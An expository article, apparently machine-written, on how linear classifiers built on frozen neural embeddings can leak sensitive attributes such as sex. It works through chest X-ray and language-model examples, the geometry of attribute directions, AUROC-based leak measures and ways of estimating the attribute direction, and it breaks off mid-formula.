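# How linear classifiers on learned representations leak sensitive attributes: measuring and removing the leak

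## What it means for a linear classifier to leak a sensitive attribute

A linear classifier takes a list of numbers describing a case, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the products and a constant to get a score. It may then sort the case into a class by comparing the score with a cut-off. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or medical history, that the output should not reveal. The classifier leaks the attribute when someone who sees the output can infer the attribute better than they could from knowing only each group's share of the population.

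A classifier can leak a sensitive attribute without receiving it as input. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that a predictor can depend on a protected variable such as gender because the features it does receive may be correlated with that variable.

### From image to score

A hospital might want software to flag chest X-rays showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A digital X-ray can hold a million pixels, and a single pixel means very little, so the hospital first passes the image through a neural network that someone else has trained. As Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, the network applies a series of non-linear transformations to the image, and its second-to-last layer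 holds a much shorter list of numbers (1,024 in the network DenseNet-121). This list is the representation, or embedding, written x. Glocker and colleagues stress that its entries carry no meaning that a person could look up, so the hospital cannot just find the "sex" entry and delete it.

The classifier reads this list. If x has d entries, the classifier has d weights and a constant b, and it computes

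$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b = w \cdot x + b$$

The number s is the score, and a higher score means a stronger suspicion of effusion. Many systems rescale the score to between 0 and 1 so that it looks like a probability, which leaves the order of the patients unchanged. The decision is a yes or no, made by flagging the patient if s is greater than a threshold t. Moving the threshold changes how many true cases the rule catches and how many false alarms it raises, but it doesn't change the score. Credit scoring works the same way. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the example of FICO scores, which lenders in the United States use to predict default.

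To find the weights, the hospital collects old X-rays with known diagnoses (the task label Y, which is 1 for effusion and 0 otherwise) and runs an algorithm that adjusts w and b until the scores separate the sick from the healthy. It usually leaves the network underneath frozen, meaning that it changes none of the network's internal settings, because training only a small classifier on the finished embeddings takes less labelled data, time and computing power. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (Kiraly, Baur and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of Google medical models designed to supply embeddings to other developers. One of the X-ray models learned from more than a million chest radiographs from nine hospitals in India and the United States, a scale few hospitals could match. For CT scans, Kiraly and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary processors, without specialised chips. *Frozen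 Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinical software increasingly bases all its task-specific decisions on one fixed-length embedding per image.

Freezing the network matters for leakage because the hospital cannot choose what x contains. It controls only the classifier's weights, constant and threshold. The network's builders could not know which diseases later users would look for, so they had good reason to preserve any information that might be useful, and some of it will have nothing to do with effusion. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) makes a similar point about language models, which have to support tasks that nobody has specified in advance.

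### Who sees what

Suppose the hospital keeps the images and the representations on its own machines. It sends a regional triage service a file with a patient number and a score on each line. The service sorts the file and tells each ward whom to call back, so the ward sees only a yes or a no for each patient. The file has no column for sex, the sensitive attribute Z in this example (1 for women, 0 for men).

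The representation is seen by the fewest people in this arrangement, though perhaps by more than the hospital assumes. Kiraly and colleagues offer their models in two ways. A user can upload images to an endpoint that Google runs and receive embeddings, or can download the model and run it in-house. Whoever runs an endpoint also handles the images, and Google accepts only de-identified data there, for research. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) treats embeddings as a privacy risk in their own right, since they can reveal a person's sex even when nobody trained the model to detect it. Hospitals may also share embeddings with research partners, on the weak assumption that unlabelled numbers reveal nothing.

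The triage service receives the score, and the ward and the patient receive the decision. The hospital computes the score from the representation, and the service computes the decision from the score, so each step can lose information about sex but cannot add any. A representation might therefore reveal the sex of almost every patient while the score reveals nobody's. But the score can still reveal sex, even though it is a single number, if the weights happen to capture that information.

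Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple make much the same comparison in a different kind of system. They give an image to a model that handles both pictures and text, ask whether a certain object is in it, and request a one-word reply. Then they test what else they can recover about the image from the model's internal states, from the scores it assigns to candidate words, and from the smaller set of scores behind "yes" and "no". They are concerned because many commercial services show users the top 20 word scores, which a model's owner may consider harmless by-products of the answer.

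Security researchers have names for these levels of access. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) calls an attempt to infer an attribute a black-box attack if it relies on the model's predictions and a white-box attack if it relies on the embeddings. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) further divides black-box attacks by whether they use soft labels, which are scores, or hard labels, which are decisions.

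At every level, an auditor has to compare the inference with what someone could have guessed anyway. If 60 per cent of the hospital's patients are men, the triage service can guess "man" each time and be right 60 per cent of the time without opening the file. Leakage is the improvement over this baseline. In the US census data that Aalmoes and colleagues use, 90 per cent of the records belong to white people, so an attacker with 90 per cent accuracy on race may have learned nothing. They therefore calculate accuracy within each group and average the two, so that blind guessing scores 50 per cent whatever the group sizes.

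### Two clouds on graph paper

A real representation has hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the geometry. Each patient is then a point (x₁, x₂) on a plane. In this example, the men's points form a round cloud centred on their mean, (3, 4), and the women's points form a round cloud of the same size centred on theirs, (5, 4). The attribute direction Δ is the vector from the men's mean to the women's, which is (2, 0).

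Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive when people who are above average on one tend to be above average on the other, negative when they tend to be below, and zero when there is no straight-line trend. On this sheet, x₁ has a positive covariance with being a woman and x₂ has none, so the covariances also give the eastward direction. The within-group covariance Σ describes the shape of one group's cloud of dots, including how widely they scatter around their centre and whether the cloud is tilted.

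The classifier's weights also form an arrow, and the classifier scores a patient by how far along that arrow the patient's dot lies. If w points due east with length 1 and b is zero, the score is x₁, which averages 3 for men and 5 for women. The triage service can then guess a patient's sex fairly well from the score, and the tighter the clouds are, the better the guess. If w points due north instead, the score is x₂, and both groups average 4. This w is orthogonal to Δ, which points east, meaning that the two arrows are at right angles and w · Δ = 0. If the clouds are round and equal in size, the northward score contains no information about sex. For arrows in between, the leak depends on the angle. If patients with effusion also tend to lie further north than healthy ones, the hospital can use the northward score to detect effusion without leaking sex.

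The usual measure of how far a score separates two groups is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). When the groups are women and men, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man. If two women score 3 and 5 and two men score 2 and 4, the woman scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means that every woman scores above every man. A value of 0 means that every man scores above every woman, which reveals just as much. At 0.5, knowing which of a man and a woman scored higher doesn't help identify the woman. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it describes the score rather than the decision. Medical papers mostly use the AUROC to report how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones, so an auditor has to check which two groups a given AUROC compares.

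### Encoded and used

An attribute is encoded in a representation if a probe, a classifier used only for measurement, can predict it from that representation. The auditor freezes the network, gathers the representations of patients whose sex is on record, trains a small classifier to predict sex from x, and checks its predictions on other patients. The method is well established in research on language models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a typical case, in which researchers train a probe to recover the tense of the main verb from a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

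An attribute is used if the task classifier's output depends on it. An attribute can be encoded without being used. In the graph-paper example, a probe for sex would do well by using the eastward direction, but the output of a disease classifier pointing north would not depend on that direction. People in the field have conflated being encoded with being used. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) records the view that a linear probe, because it is so simple, finds the features that the original model relies on.

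Glocker and colleagues illustrate the difference with coloured shapes, where the main task is to classify colour and the worry is that shape influences the result. Sometimes the features that separate the colours are useless for shape, and a probe for shape fails. Sometimes colour and shape are so entangled that solving one task partly solves the other. In an intermediate case, both tasks use the same features but weight them differently, so a probe can predict shape perfectly even though shape has no effect on the colour classifier's output. A successful probe does not distinguish this harmless case from the entangled one, and Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. A failed probe is more informative, because a classifier can hardly use information that is missing from its features.

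Later work mostly accepts this limit. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) probes X-ray embeddings for sensitive attributes and warns that finding them does not prove that downstream classifiers use them as shortcuts. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) concludes that a successful probe identifies a setting where a classifier could use the attribute, and where it is worth testing directly whether it does.

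What an auditor should check depends on what the hospital shares. If it shares representations, encoding the attribute is enough to leak it, because any recipient with some labelled examples can train a probe to predict it. If it shares only scores, the leak depends on whether the classifier's weights pick up the attribute, which a probe on x cannot show.

### Two kinds of harm

The more obvious harm is that a recipient learns something private. Aalmoes and colleagues describe how this can happen when the recipient sees only outputs. The recipient needs auxiliary records of people whose score and attribute it already knows. It trains an attack model on those records to predict the attribute from the score, then applies the model to everyone else. The triage service could do this if it already knew the sex of a few hundred patients from other paperwork. Aalmoes and colleagues acknowledge that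 their setup favors the attacker, since they mostly assume that the auxiliary records come from the same population as the targets.

The procedure that reveals a patient's sex works for any attribute that shifts the score, including ones that may be more sensitive, such as a past diagnosis. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) describe an earlier attack that inferred patients' genetic markers from a model's recommended dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. That attacker had more information than the triage service has, because it knew the patient's other details and the marker was one of the model's inputs.

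The other harm is that people can be treated differently because of a stand-in for a protected trait, even if nobody involved knows or cares who belongs to which group. If the hospital's weights point partly east, women will tend to score higher than equally sick men, so a single threshold will call more of the women back. Leaving sex out of the inputs, a remedy known as "fairness through unawareness", does not prevent this. Hardt and colleagues dismiss the remedy because other features usually contain redundant encodings of the trait, meaning that they predict it well enough to replace it. One harm can also lead to the other. In an example from Aalmoes and colleagues, someone who infers an applicant's race from the output of a model that predicts mortgage eligibility has breached the applicant's privacy, and may go on to discriminate.

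This literature often uses two definitions of fair treatment. Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of the attribute, so that men and women are equally likely to be flagged. Equalised odds requires independence only among people with the same task label, so that sick men and sick women are equally likely to be flagged, as are healthy men and healthy women. Both definitions also apply to scores. Hardt and colleagues note that if a score satisfies equalised odds, so does every decision made by applying a single threshold to it.

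A classifier can satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity when the disease is more common in one group. Suppose effusion is more common among the hospital's male patients and the classifier makes no errors. It flags exactly the patients who have effusion, which satisfies equalised odds, but it flags a larger share of men than of women, which violates demographic parity. A recipient who sees a flag can then infer that the patient is more likely to be a man than the group shares suggest. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity as a fairness rule because it forbids a perfect diagnosis in cases like this. They add that parity can hold even when a decision-maker picks carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the rates match. Parity suits privacy better, though, because a recipient who sees only a decision that is independent of sex learns nothing about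 sex from it. A hospital therefore has reason to want parity in the scores if it is worried about what the triage service can infer, but it will care more about equalised odds if its concern is missed effusions in women.

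## How leakage depends on the angle between classifier and attribute direction

In the graph-paper example, a score revealed sex when it pointed east but not when it pointed north. If we assume something about the shape of the two clouds, a short calculation gives the leak for every direction in between. Diaz and colleagues make about the simplest such assumption. They want to work out when an auditor can trust a failed attack, but their model also shows how the leak depends on the angle.

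### Two bell curves

Half the patients are women (Z = 1) and half are men (Z = 0). Within each group, the representations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so Σ is the identity matrix. The women's mean is u and the men's is −u, where u is a vector of length 1. The attribute direction Δ is therefore 2u, and the means are two standard deviations apart. The weight vector w also has length 1, and the constant b is zero.

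A weighted sum of Gaussian entries is Gaussian, so each group's scores follow a bell curve. Its standard deviation is 1 whichever way w points, because each group's representations have the same spread in every direction. The women's average score is μ = w · u, and the men's is −μ. Since w and u both have length 1, μ is the cosine of the angle between them. The leak depends only on μ, however many entries the representation has.

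The triage service sees a score s and wants to know the patient's sex. It should compare the heights of the two bell curves at s:

$$\frac{P(Z=1\mid s)}{P(Z=0\mid s)}=\frac{e^{-(s-\mu)^2/2}}{e^{-(s+\mu)^2/2}}=e^{2\mu s}$$

The terms in s² and μ² cancel, which leaves only the product of the two. Diaz and colleagues label the groups +1 and −1 and look for the guess with the smallest expected squared error. That guess is the average label among people with score s, or the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1:

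$$\frac{e^{2\mu s}-1}{e^{2\mu s}+1}=\tanh(\mu s)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The sign of the result gives the guess and its size gives the confidence. If μ is zero, the result is zero for every score, and the service has learned nothing. Diaz and colleagues note that the score and the attribute are independent only in that case, so in this model any departure from a right angle leaks something. (They also restrict scores to between −3 and 3, for technical reasons that don't affect the formula.)

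Radio engineers also use this formula. *MMSE Bound for MIMO Channel* (2021) gives it as the best estimate of a signal that is either +1 or −1 and is received with added Gaussian noise, with the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio in place of μ. The classifier is in effect a noisy channel that transmits the patient's sex, and at a cosine of 0.1 the noise has 100 times the power of the signal.

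### From angle to accuracy

The service's best guess is "woman" when s is positive and "man" when it is negative. A woman's score is positive with probability Φ(μ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. By symmetry, the guess is right equally often for men, so its accuracy is Φ(μ). The AUROC is the probability that a random woman scores higher than a random man. Her score minus his has mean 2μ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the AUROC is Φ(2μ/√2), or Φ(√2 μ).

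| Angle between w and Δ | Cosine μ | Average score, women and men | Best guess is right | AUROC | Chance that a patient scoring 2 is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 and −1 | 84.1% | 0.92 | 98% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 69.1% | 0.76 | 88% |
| 84° | 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 54.0% | 0.56 | 60% |
| 90° | 0 | 0 and 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

A negative cosine leaks as much as a positive one of the same size, since the service can simply reverse its guesses.

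Near a right angle, the leak shrinks in proportion to the cosine. Each 0.1 of cosine adds about 4 percentage points of accuracy, and each degree short of 90 adds about 0.7 points. So in this model, a small departure from a right angle causes only a small leak.

The accuracy column understates the leak for patients with extreme scores. At a cosine of 0.5, the service identifies the sex of 69 per cent of patients correctly, but a patient who scores 3 has a 95 per cent chance of being a woman. If the hospital flags everyone who scores above 2, it flags 6.7 per cent of women and 0.6 per cent of men, and more than nine in ten of the flagged patients are women.

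Accuracy can also miss the leak when the groups differ in size. The odds in the formula above must then be multiplied by the ratio of the group shares. Suppose 90 per cent of patients are men and the cosine is 0.1. The best guess switches from "man" to "woman" only at a score of about 11, which no patient will reach, so the service guesses "man" every time and gains no accuracy from the file. The scores still shift the odds for each patient, and the AUROC is still 0.56 because it compares one member of each group, regardless of the groups' sizes. Partly for this reason, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer the AUROC in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* when they compare attributes of different frequency.

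### Clouds that are not round

Real representations do not form round clouds. Some entries vary more than others, and many rise and fall together. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study probes for social bias in language models and prove a more general formula. It holds for two Gaussian groups with any within-group covariance Σ, as long as both groups share it:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

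The numerator w · Δ is the difference between the groups' average scores. The constant b doesn't appear because it raises both averages equally. The variance of the score within a group is wᵀΣw, which combines the spread of each entry and the covariances between entries according to the weights. This variance is multiplied by 2 because the AUROC compares two people's scores, and each score contributes its own variance. Φ then converts the result into a probability, as before.

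Everything that matters here is in one ratio, the standardised group gap:

$$g=\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

Let g be the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a group. The AUROC is then Φ(g/√2), and for groups of equal size the best guess of a person's group is right with probability Φ(g/2). In the model of Diaz and colleagues, g is 2μ, and these formulas reproduce the table. An auditor can compute g from only the scores and the patients' sex. If women average 0.9 and men 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, then g is 1 and the AUROC is 0.76.

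The ratio has long been used outside machine learning. In *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*, Zhang (2026) uses a version from laboratory screening, which equals g divided by √2 when the groups are independent and have equal variances. Zhang notes that multiplying the weights by a positive constant leaves it unchanged. For example, doubling every weight doubles both the gap between the averages and the spread.

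### Why the raw cosine misleads

Reporting the cosine between w and Δ without Σ is enough only when the groups form round clouds of known size. Otherwise, the same cosine can go with almost any leak. For the graph-paper patients, Δ = (2, 0). If a classifier has weights (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the groups' average scores differ by 1.2, however much the entries vary within each group. If both entries have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the AUROC is 0.80. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 5 instead, the added noise lowers the AUROC to 0.58. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC rises to 0.92.

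The cosine can also change while the leak stays the same. Suppose the network's builders multiply x₁ by 10 and the hospital divides the matching weight by 10. Every patient keeps the same score, but the weights are now (0.06, 0.8) and the attribute direction is (20, 0), so the cosine drops from 0.6 to 0.07. Someone judging by the cosine would wrongly think the leak had nearly gone.

Cain (2026) argues in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that any invertible linear change to a representation leaves a network's outputs unchanged if the inverse change is applied to the weights that read it. Cain tested this on trained image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between pairs of representations moved by 0.13 on average, and about 28 per cent of nearest neighbours changed.

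The standardised group gap depends only on the scores, so these changes of coordinates don't affect it. They can change the angle between w and Δ, but if w · Δ is zero in one set of coordinates, it is zero in all of them. An exact right angle therefore means the gap is zero in any coordinates, but we can infer little about the gap from a nearly right angle until we know Σ.

The same problem affects older measures of bias in word embeddings. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) examines the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares the cosines between sets of words. When a few directions carry most of the variance, they dominate the cosine, which may inflate or hide a bias depending on the words. The paper proposes whitening the embeddings before computing cosines. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that gives the embeddings equal variance in every direction.

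### The direction that leaks most

Whitening also shows which classifier leaks most. To make the within-group clouds round, replace x with Σ^(−1/2)x. The attribute direction becomes Σ^(−1/2)Δ, and the weights that give the same scores become Σ^(1/2)w. If φ is the angle between these two new vectors, then

$$g=D\cos\varphi,\qquad D=\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$$

Here D is the Mahalanobis distance between the groups, which is the distance between their means after whitening gives every direction a standard deviation of 1. D depends only on the representation, while cos φ is the fraction of that separation that remains in the classifier's score. The leak therefore depends on the product D cos φ, where φ is the angle in whitened coordinates.

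A cosine cannot exceed 1, so g cannot exceed D, which Hai and Li express in their proof as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. g equals D when Σ^(1/2)w is parallel to Σ^(−1/2)Δ, that is, when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, the direction of Fisher's 1936 linear discriminant. Zhang points out that finding the direction that maximises the standardised gap requires only means and covariances and does not require normality. We assume normality when we convert the gap into an AUROC.

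The leakiest direction can differ from Δ when the entries are correlated within each group. Suppose the graph-paper clouds are tilted, so that both entries have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each group. A classifier that points along Δ uses only x₁, has a gap of 2, and reaches an AUROC of 0.92. The best direction is (1, −0.8). The second entry, x₂, has the same average in both groups, so it is useless on its own for guessing sex. But it is correlated with the variation in x₁ that is unrelated to sex, so subtracting 0.8x₂ removes much of that variation. The gap rises to 3.3 and the AUROC to 0.99, even though the raw cosine with Δ falls from 1 to 0.78. Hai and Li simulated a similar case, in which a strong nuisance factor overlaps with the attribute direction. Their trained probes came within 0.005 of the best possible AUROC, while probes aligned with Δ did much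 worse as the overlap grew.

*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) concludes from Su and Liu's 1993 work that, for Gaussian groups with a shared covariance, no nonlinear combination of features outperforms the best linear one. That linear combination is the score along Σ⁻¹Δ, so the score reveals everything the representation contains about the attribute.

Making a task classifier orthogonal to the best probe for a sensitive attribute doesn't always remove the leak. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) defines two linear classifiers as orthogonal if their weight vectors are at right angles, and illustrates the idea with round Gaussian clouds. In round clouds, Σ⁻¹Δ and Δ point the same way, so a task classifier orthogonal to the best probe is also orthogonal to Δ. This doesn't hold for tilted clouds. In the tilted example,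 the weights (0.8, 1) are at right angles to the best probe (1, −0.8), yet they give an AUROC of 0.75 for sex. To equalise the average scores, w has to be orthogonal to Δ itself.

The separation D can be much larger than the 2 that Diaz and colleagues assume. Hai and Li measured it for gender, race, religion and age in six open language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. With pairs of sentences that were identical except for a marker such as "man" or "woman", D was between about 8 and 40. With freer paraphrases, tested on three of the models, it was between 2.8 and 14. These sentences name the group outright, so text that only hints at it should give smaller values. Still, at a D of 20, a whitened cosine of 0.1 gives a gap of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92, the same leak as a perfectly aligned classifier in the table.

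### What a random direction leaks

A classifier whose weights had nothing to do with sex would still not be exactly orthogonal to Δ. We can model its direction as a random unit vector in d dimensions, with the axes chosen so that Δ lies along the first one. The cosine is then the vector's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the typical cosine, positive or negative, is 1/√d. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses this argument to show that random points on a high-dimensional sphere gather near its equator. For 768 entries, a common length for text representations, the typical cosine is 0.036, or about two degrees from a right angle. For the hospital's 1,024 entries it is 0.031.

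In the model of Diaz and colleagues, a cosine of 0.036 between the classifier and the attribute direction lets the service guess sex correctly 51.4 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.52. Random directions in many dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal, so a classifier needs no special design to leak this little. In 768 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in a hundred would have a cosine as large as 0.1, so a trained classifier with that cosine has probably learned something related to the attribute.

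Training pushes w towards whatever predicts the task label, and if that differs between the groups, w will tend to lean towards Δ or away from it. A random direction is therefore only a benchmark for trained weights, but even a random direction leaks when D is large. Hai and Li measured a D of 13.3 for gender in BERT's 768-entry representations of their template sentences. A direction picked at random after whitening would typically have a gap of 0.48 there, and an AUROC of 0.63, or 0.37 if it pointed the other way.

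### When orthogonal means independent

The bottom row of the table, where the score carries no information about sex, assumes that scores are Gaussian within each group and that the groups have the same covariance. A Gaussian distribution depends only on its mean and standard deviation. When w · Δ is zero, men and women have the same mean score, and the shared covariance gives them the same standard deviation, so their score distributions are identical. The score is then independent of sex, and so is any decision based on it alone.

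The Gaussian assumption has some theoretical support. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) describes a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look close to Gaussian if the data vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal to one another. A linear score is such a projection, but its direction comes from training and may be one of the exceptions, so it is worth plotting each group's scores before relying on the formula.

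*ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) gives the AUROC for Gaussian groups with different covariances. When the group means are equal, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 in every direction, even though the group with more widely spread scores would be overrepresented at the extremes.

Without either assumption, orthogonality guarantees only that the average scores are equal. If p is the share of women, the covariance between the score and Z is p(1 − p) w · Δ for any data distribution, so orthogonality makes it zero. He et al. warn that zero covariance implies neither independence nor an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose every man scores 4, while two-thirds of the women score 5 and the rest score 2. Both groups average 4, so w · Δ is zero. But a random woman outscores a random man two times in three, so the AUROC is 2/3, and the scores reveal every patient's sex because all the men and none of the women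 score 4.

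## Estimating the attribute direction

The calculations so far treated Δ as known. In practice, an auditor has to estimate the direction from the representations of a sample of people whose sensitive attribute is on record. The usual estimates are the difference between the group averages, the weight vector of a probe, and the average change within matched pairs of inputs. These can point in very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how language models rank competing instructions, computed the mean difference and the weights of a logistic-regression probe in Llama-3.1-8B. Both separated the two classes cleanly, but the absolute cosine between them averaged only 0.069, compared with a typical value of 0.016 for two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space.

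### The difference in means

To estimate Δ directly, the hospital averages the women's representations, averages the men's, and subtracts one average from the other. The dot product of the classifier's weights and this estimate is exactly the difference between the groups' average scores in the sample, however the data are distributed. No other direction does this for every classifier, apart from rescaled copies of the estimate, so this is the direction to use when testing whether average scores differ.

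An auditor with one fixed classifier can compare the groups' average scores instead of estimating the vector, which is also statistically easier. When the gap is small, the standard error of the standardised group gap is about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of women and men. With 100 of each, the standard error is 0.14, regardless of the representation's dimension. A measured gap of zero would then be compatible with a true gap of 0.28, or an AUROC of 0.58.

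Repairing a classifier requires the whole vector, which takes far more data to estimate. After whitening, each of the d entries has its own sampling error, and these errors form a vector of length √(d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)). For the hospital's 1,024 entries and 100 patients per group, that length is 4.5. If the true separation D is 2, the error is more than twice as large as the separation, and the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.4. Raising the cosine to 0.95 would take about 4,700 patients per group.

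The same error makes groups look further apart than they are. Hai and Li simulated 300 representations of 768 entries from two groups that did not differ, and the standard estimate of D was 3.24. The formula above gives 3.2 for two groups of 150. They recommend cross-fitting: splitting the sample, estimating Δ separately in each half, and combining the two estimates in the formula for D². Errors in one half are unrelated to errors in the other, so their product averages to zero, whereas the square of a single error is always positive. Cross-fitting reduced the estimate to 0.50.

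Means are also sensitive to outliers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a central point with as many data points as possible on every side. Finding this point exactly takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions, so the paper recommends the mean in practice. A direction between medians would also no longer give the difference in average scores.

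### Why probe weights point elsewhere

Neuroscientists met this problem when using classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine two measurement channels. One records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first to remove the heartbeat, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first although it contains none of the brain signal. They warn that a surgeon who read such weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

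They call the weights a filter, because they have to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern is the way the signal shows up in the data, which for a binary attribute is the mean difference. The tilted clouds of the previous section show what happens when an auditor confuses the two. There, Δ is (2, 0), both entries have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and their correlation is 0.8. The best probe weights are

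$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.6\\-4.4\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

| Classifier weights | Cosine with the best probe | Cosine with Δ | Standardised group gap | AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.78 | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| (1, 0) | 0.78 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
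| (0.8, 1) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | −0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An auditor who took the probe's weights for the attribute direction would approve (0.8, 1), which leaks, and reject (0, 1), which doesn't.

Haufe and colleagues prove that multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the data recovers the pattern, up to scale. Here Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points in the same direction as Δ. This product is the covariance between each entry of the representation and the probe's score. It is exactly proportional to Δ for a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, and approximately so for other probes. If labelled data are available, subtracting one group's mean from the other's is simpler.

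Inverting the covariance matrix Σ divides by variance, so a fitted probe can put very large weight on directions in which the data hardly vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a least-squares probe with more than 90 per cent of its weight on a single direction whose variance was about 10⁻¹⁸. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, moved the weight to directions that did affect the model, but the result then depends on the size of the penalty. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found the largest weights so sensitive to the penalty size that it left logistic-regression probes out of its main analysis.

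Support vector machines, another common kind of probe, choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that the weights therefore depend only on the points at the edges of the groups. In their tests on word vectors, one round of removing the mean difference hid gender from linear classifiers, while removing the direction given by the support vector machine's weights took 10 to 15 rounds.

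A probe is still the right tool for measuring how much a representation could reveal, since its weights are trained to give the best separation. The mean difference may work nearly as well even for this purpose. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) looked for a direction separating true from false statements in language models. Probes built from mean differences were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more influence on the models' outputs.

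### Matched pairs

With text, an auditor can write the same sentence twice, once about a man and once about a woman, and subtract one representation from the other. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this cancels whatever the two inputs share. The average of the pair differences equals the difference in means over the same sentences, so the advantage of pairing comes from the data. Pairs balance the groups on everything except the attribute, and fewer examples are needed because less irrelevant variation remains.

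*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the two approaches geometrically: a probe learns the orientation of a plane that separates the classes, while pairs show how far and in what direction a representation moves when the attribute changes. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the approaches in image networks in *Navigating Neural Space*. To get each image with and without a feature, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and swapped the parts of synthetic birds. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, the difference between class means matched the change within pairs more closely than the classifier weights did, although the classifier weights separated the two classes better. Some of that agreement follows from arithmetic, because averaging the pair differences gives a difference between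 means.

Pairs that differ only in a gender marker can miss part of the leak. A hospital cannot produce the female version of a man's X-ray, and even in text, men and women differ in more than their pronouns. Hai and Li trained a probe only on sentences with an explicit marker, such as "man" or "woman", then tested it on sentences about 16 occupations that never mentioned gender. In the six language models they studied, the probe separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. A probe trained directly on the unmarked sentences reached 1.00 in all six, so the marker direction captured only part of the gender-related information in those sentences. If a classifier of job applications is orthogonal to the he/she direction but sensitive to occupation, its average scores can still differ between real men and women. The auditor should therefore estimate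 Δ from data on the kind of people the classifier will score, and use pairs to measure the effect of changing only the marker.

### When few inputs carry any sign of the attribute

Hai and Li open with an auditor who probes one model for gender and gets three different results. The probe's AUROC is 1.0 on matched sentences, 0.70 on realistic text in which about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer demographic markers.

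Their explanation starts from the share α of inputs that carry a marker. Marked inputs form two Gaussian groups separated by D. Unmarked inputs have the same spread, lie halfway between the groups, and reveal nothing. Now draw one input from each group. Both are marked with probability α², and the full separation D applies. Exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1 − α), and the separation is D/2. Otherwise the probe can only guess. The best possible AUROC is therefore

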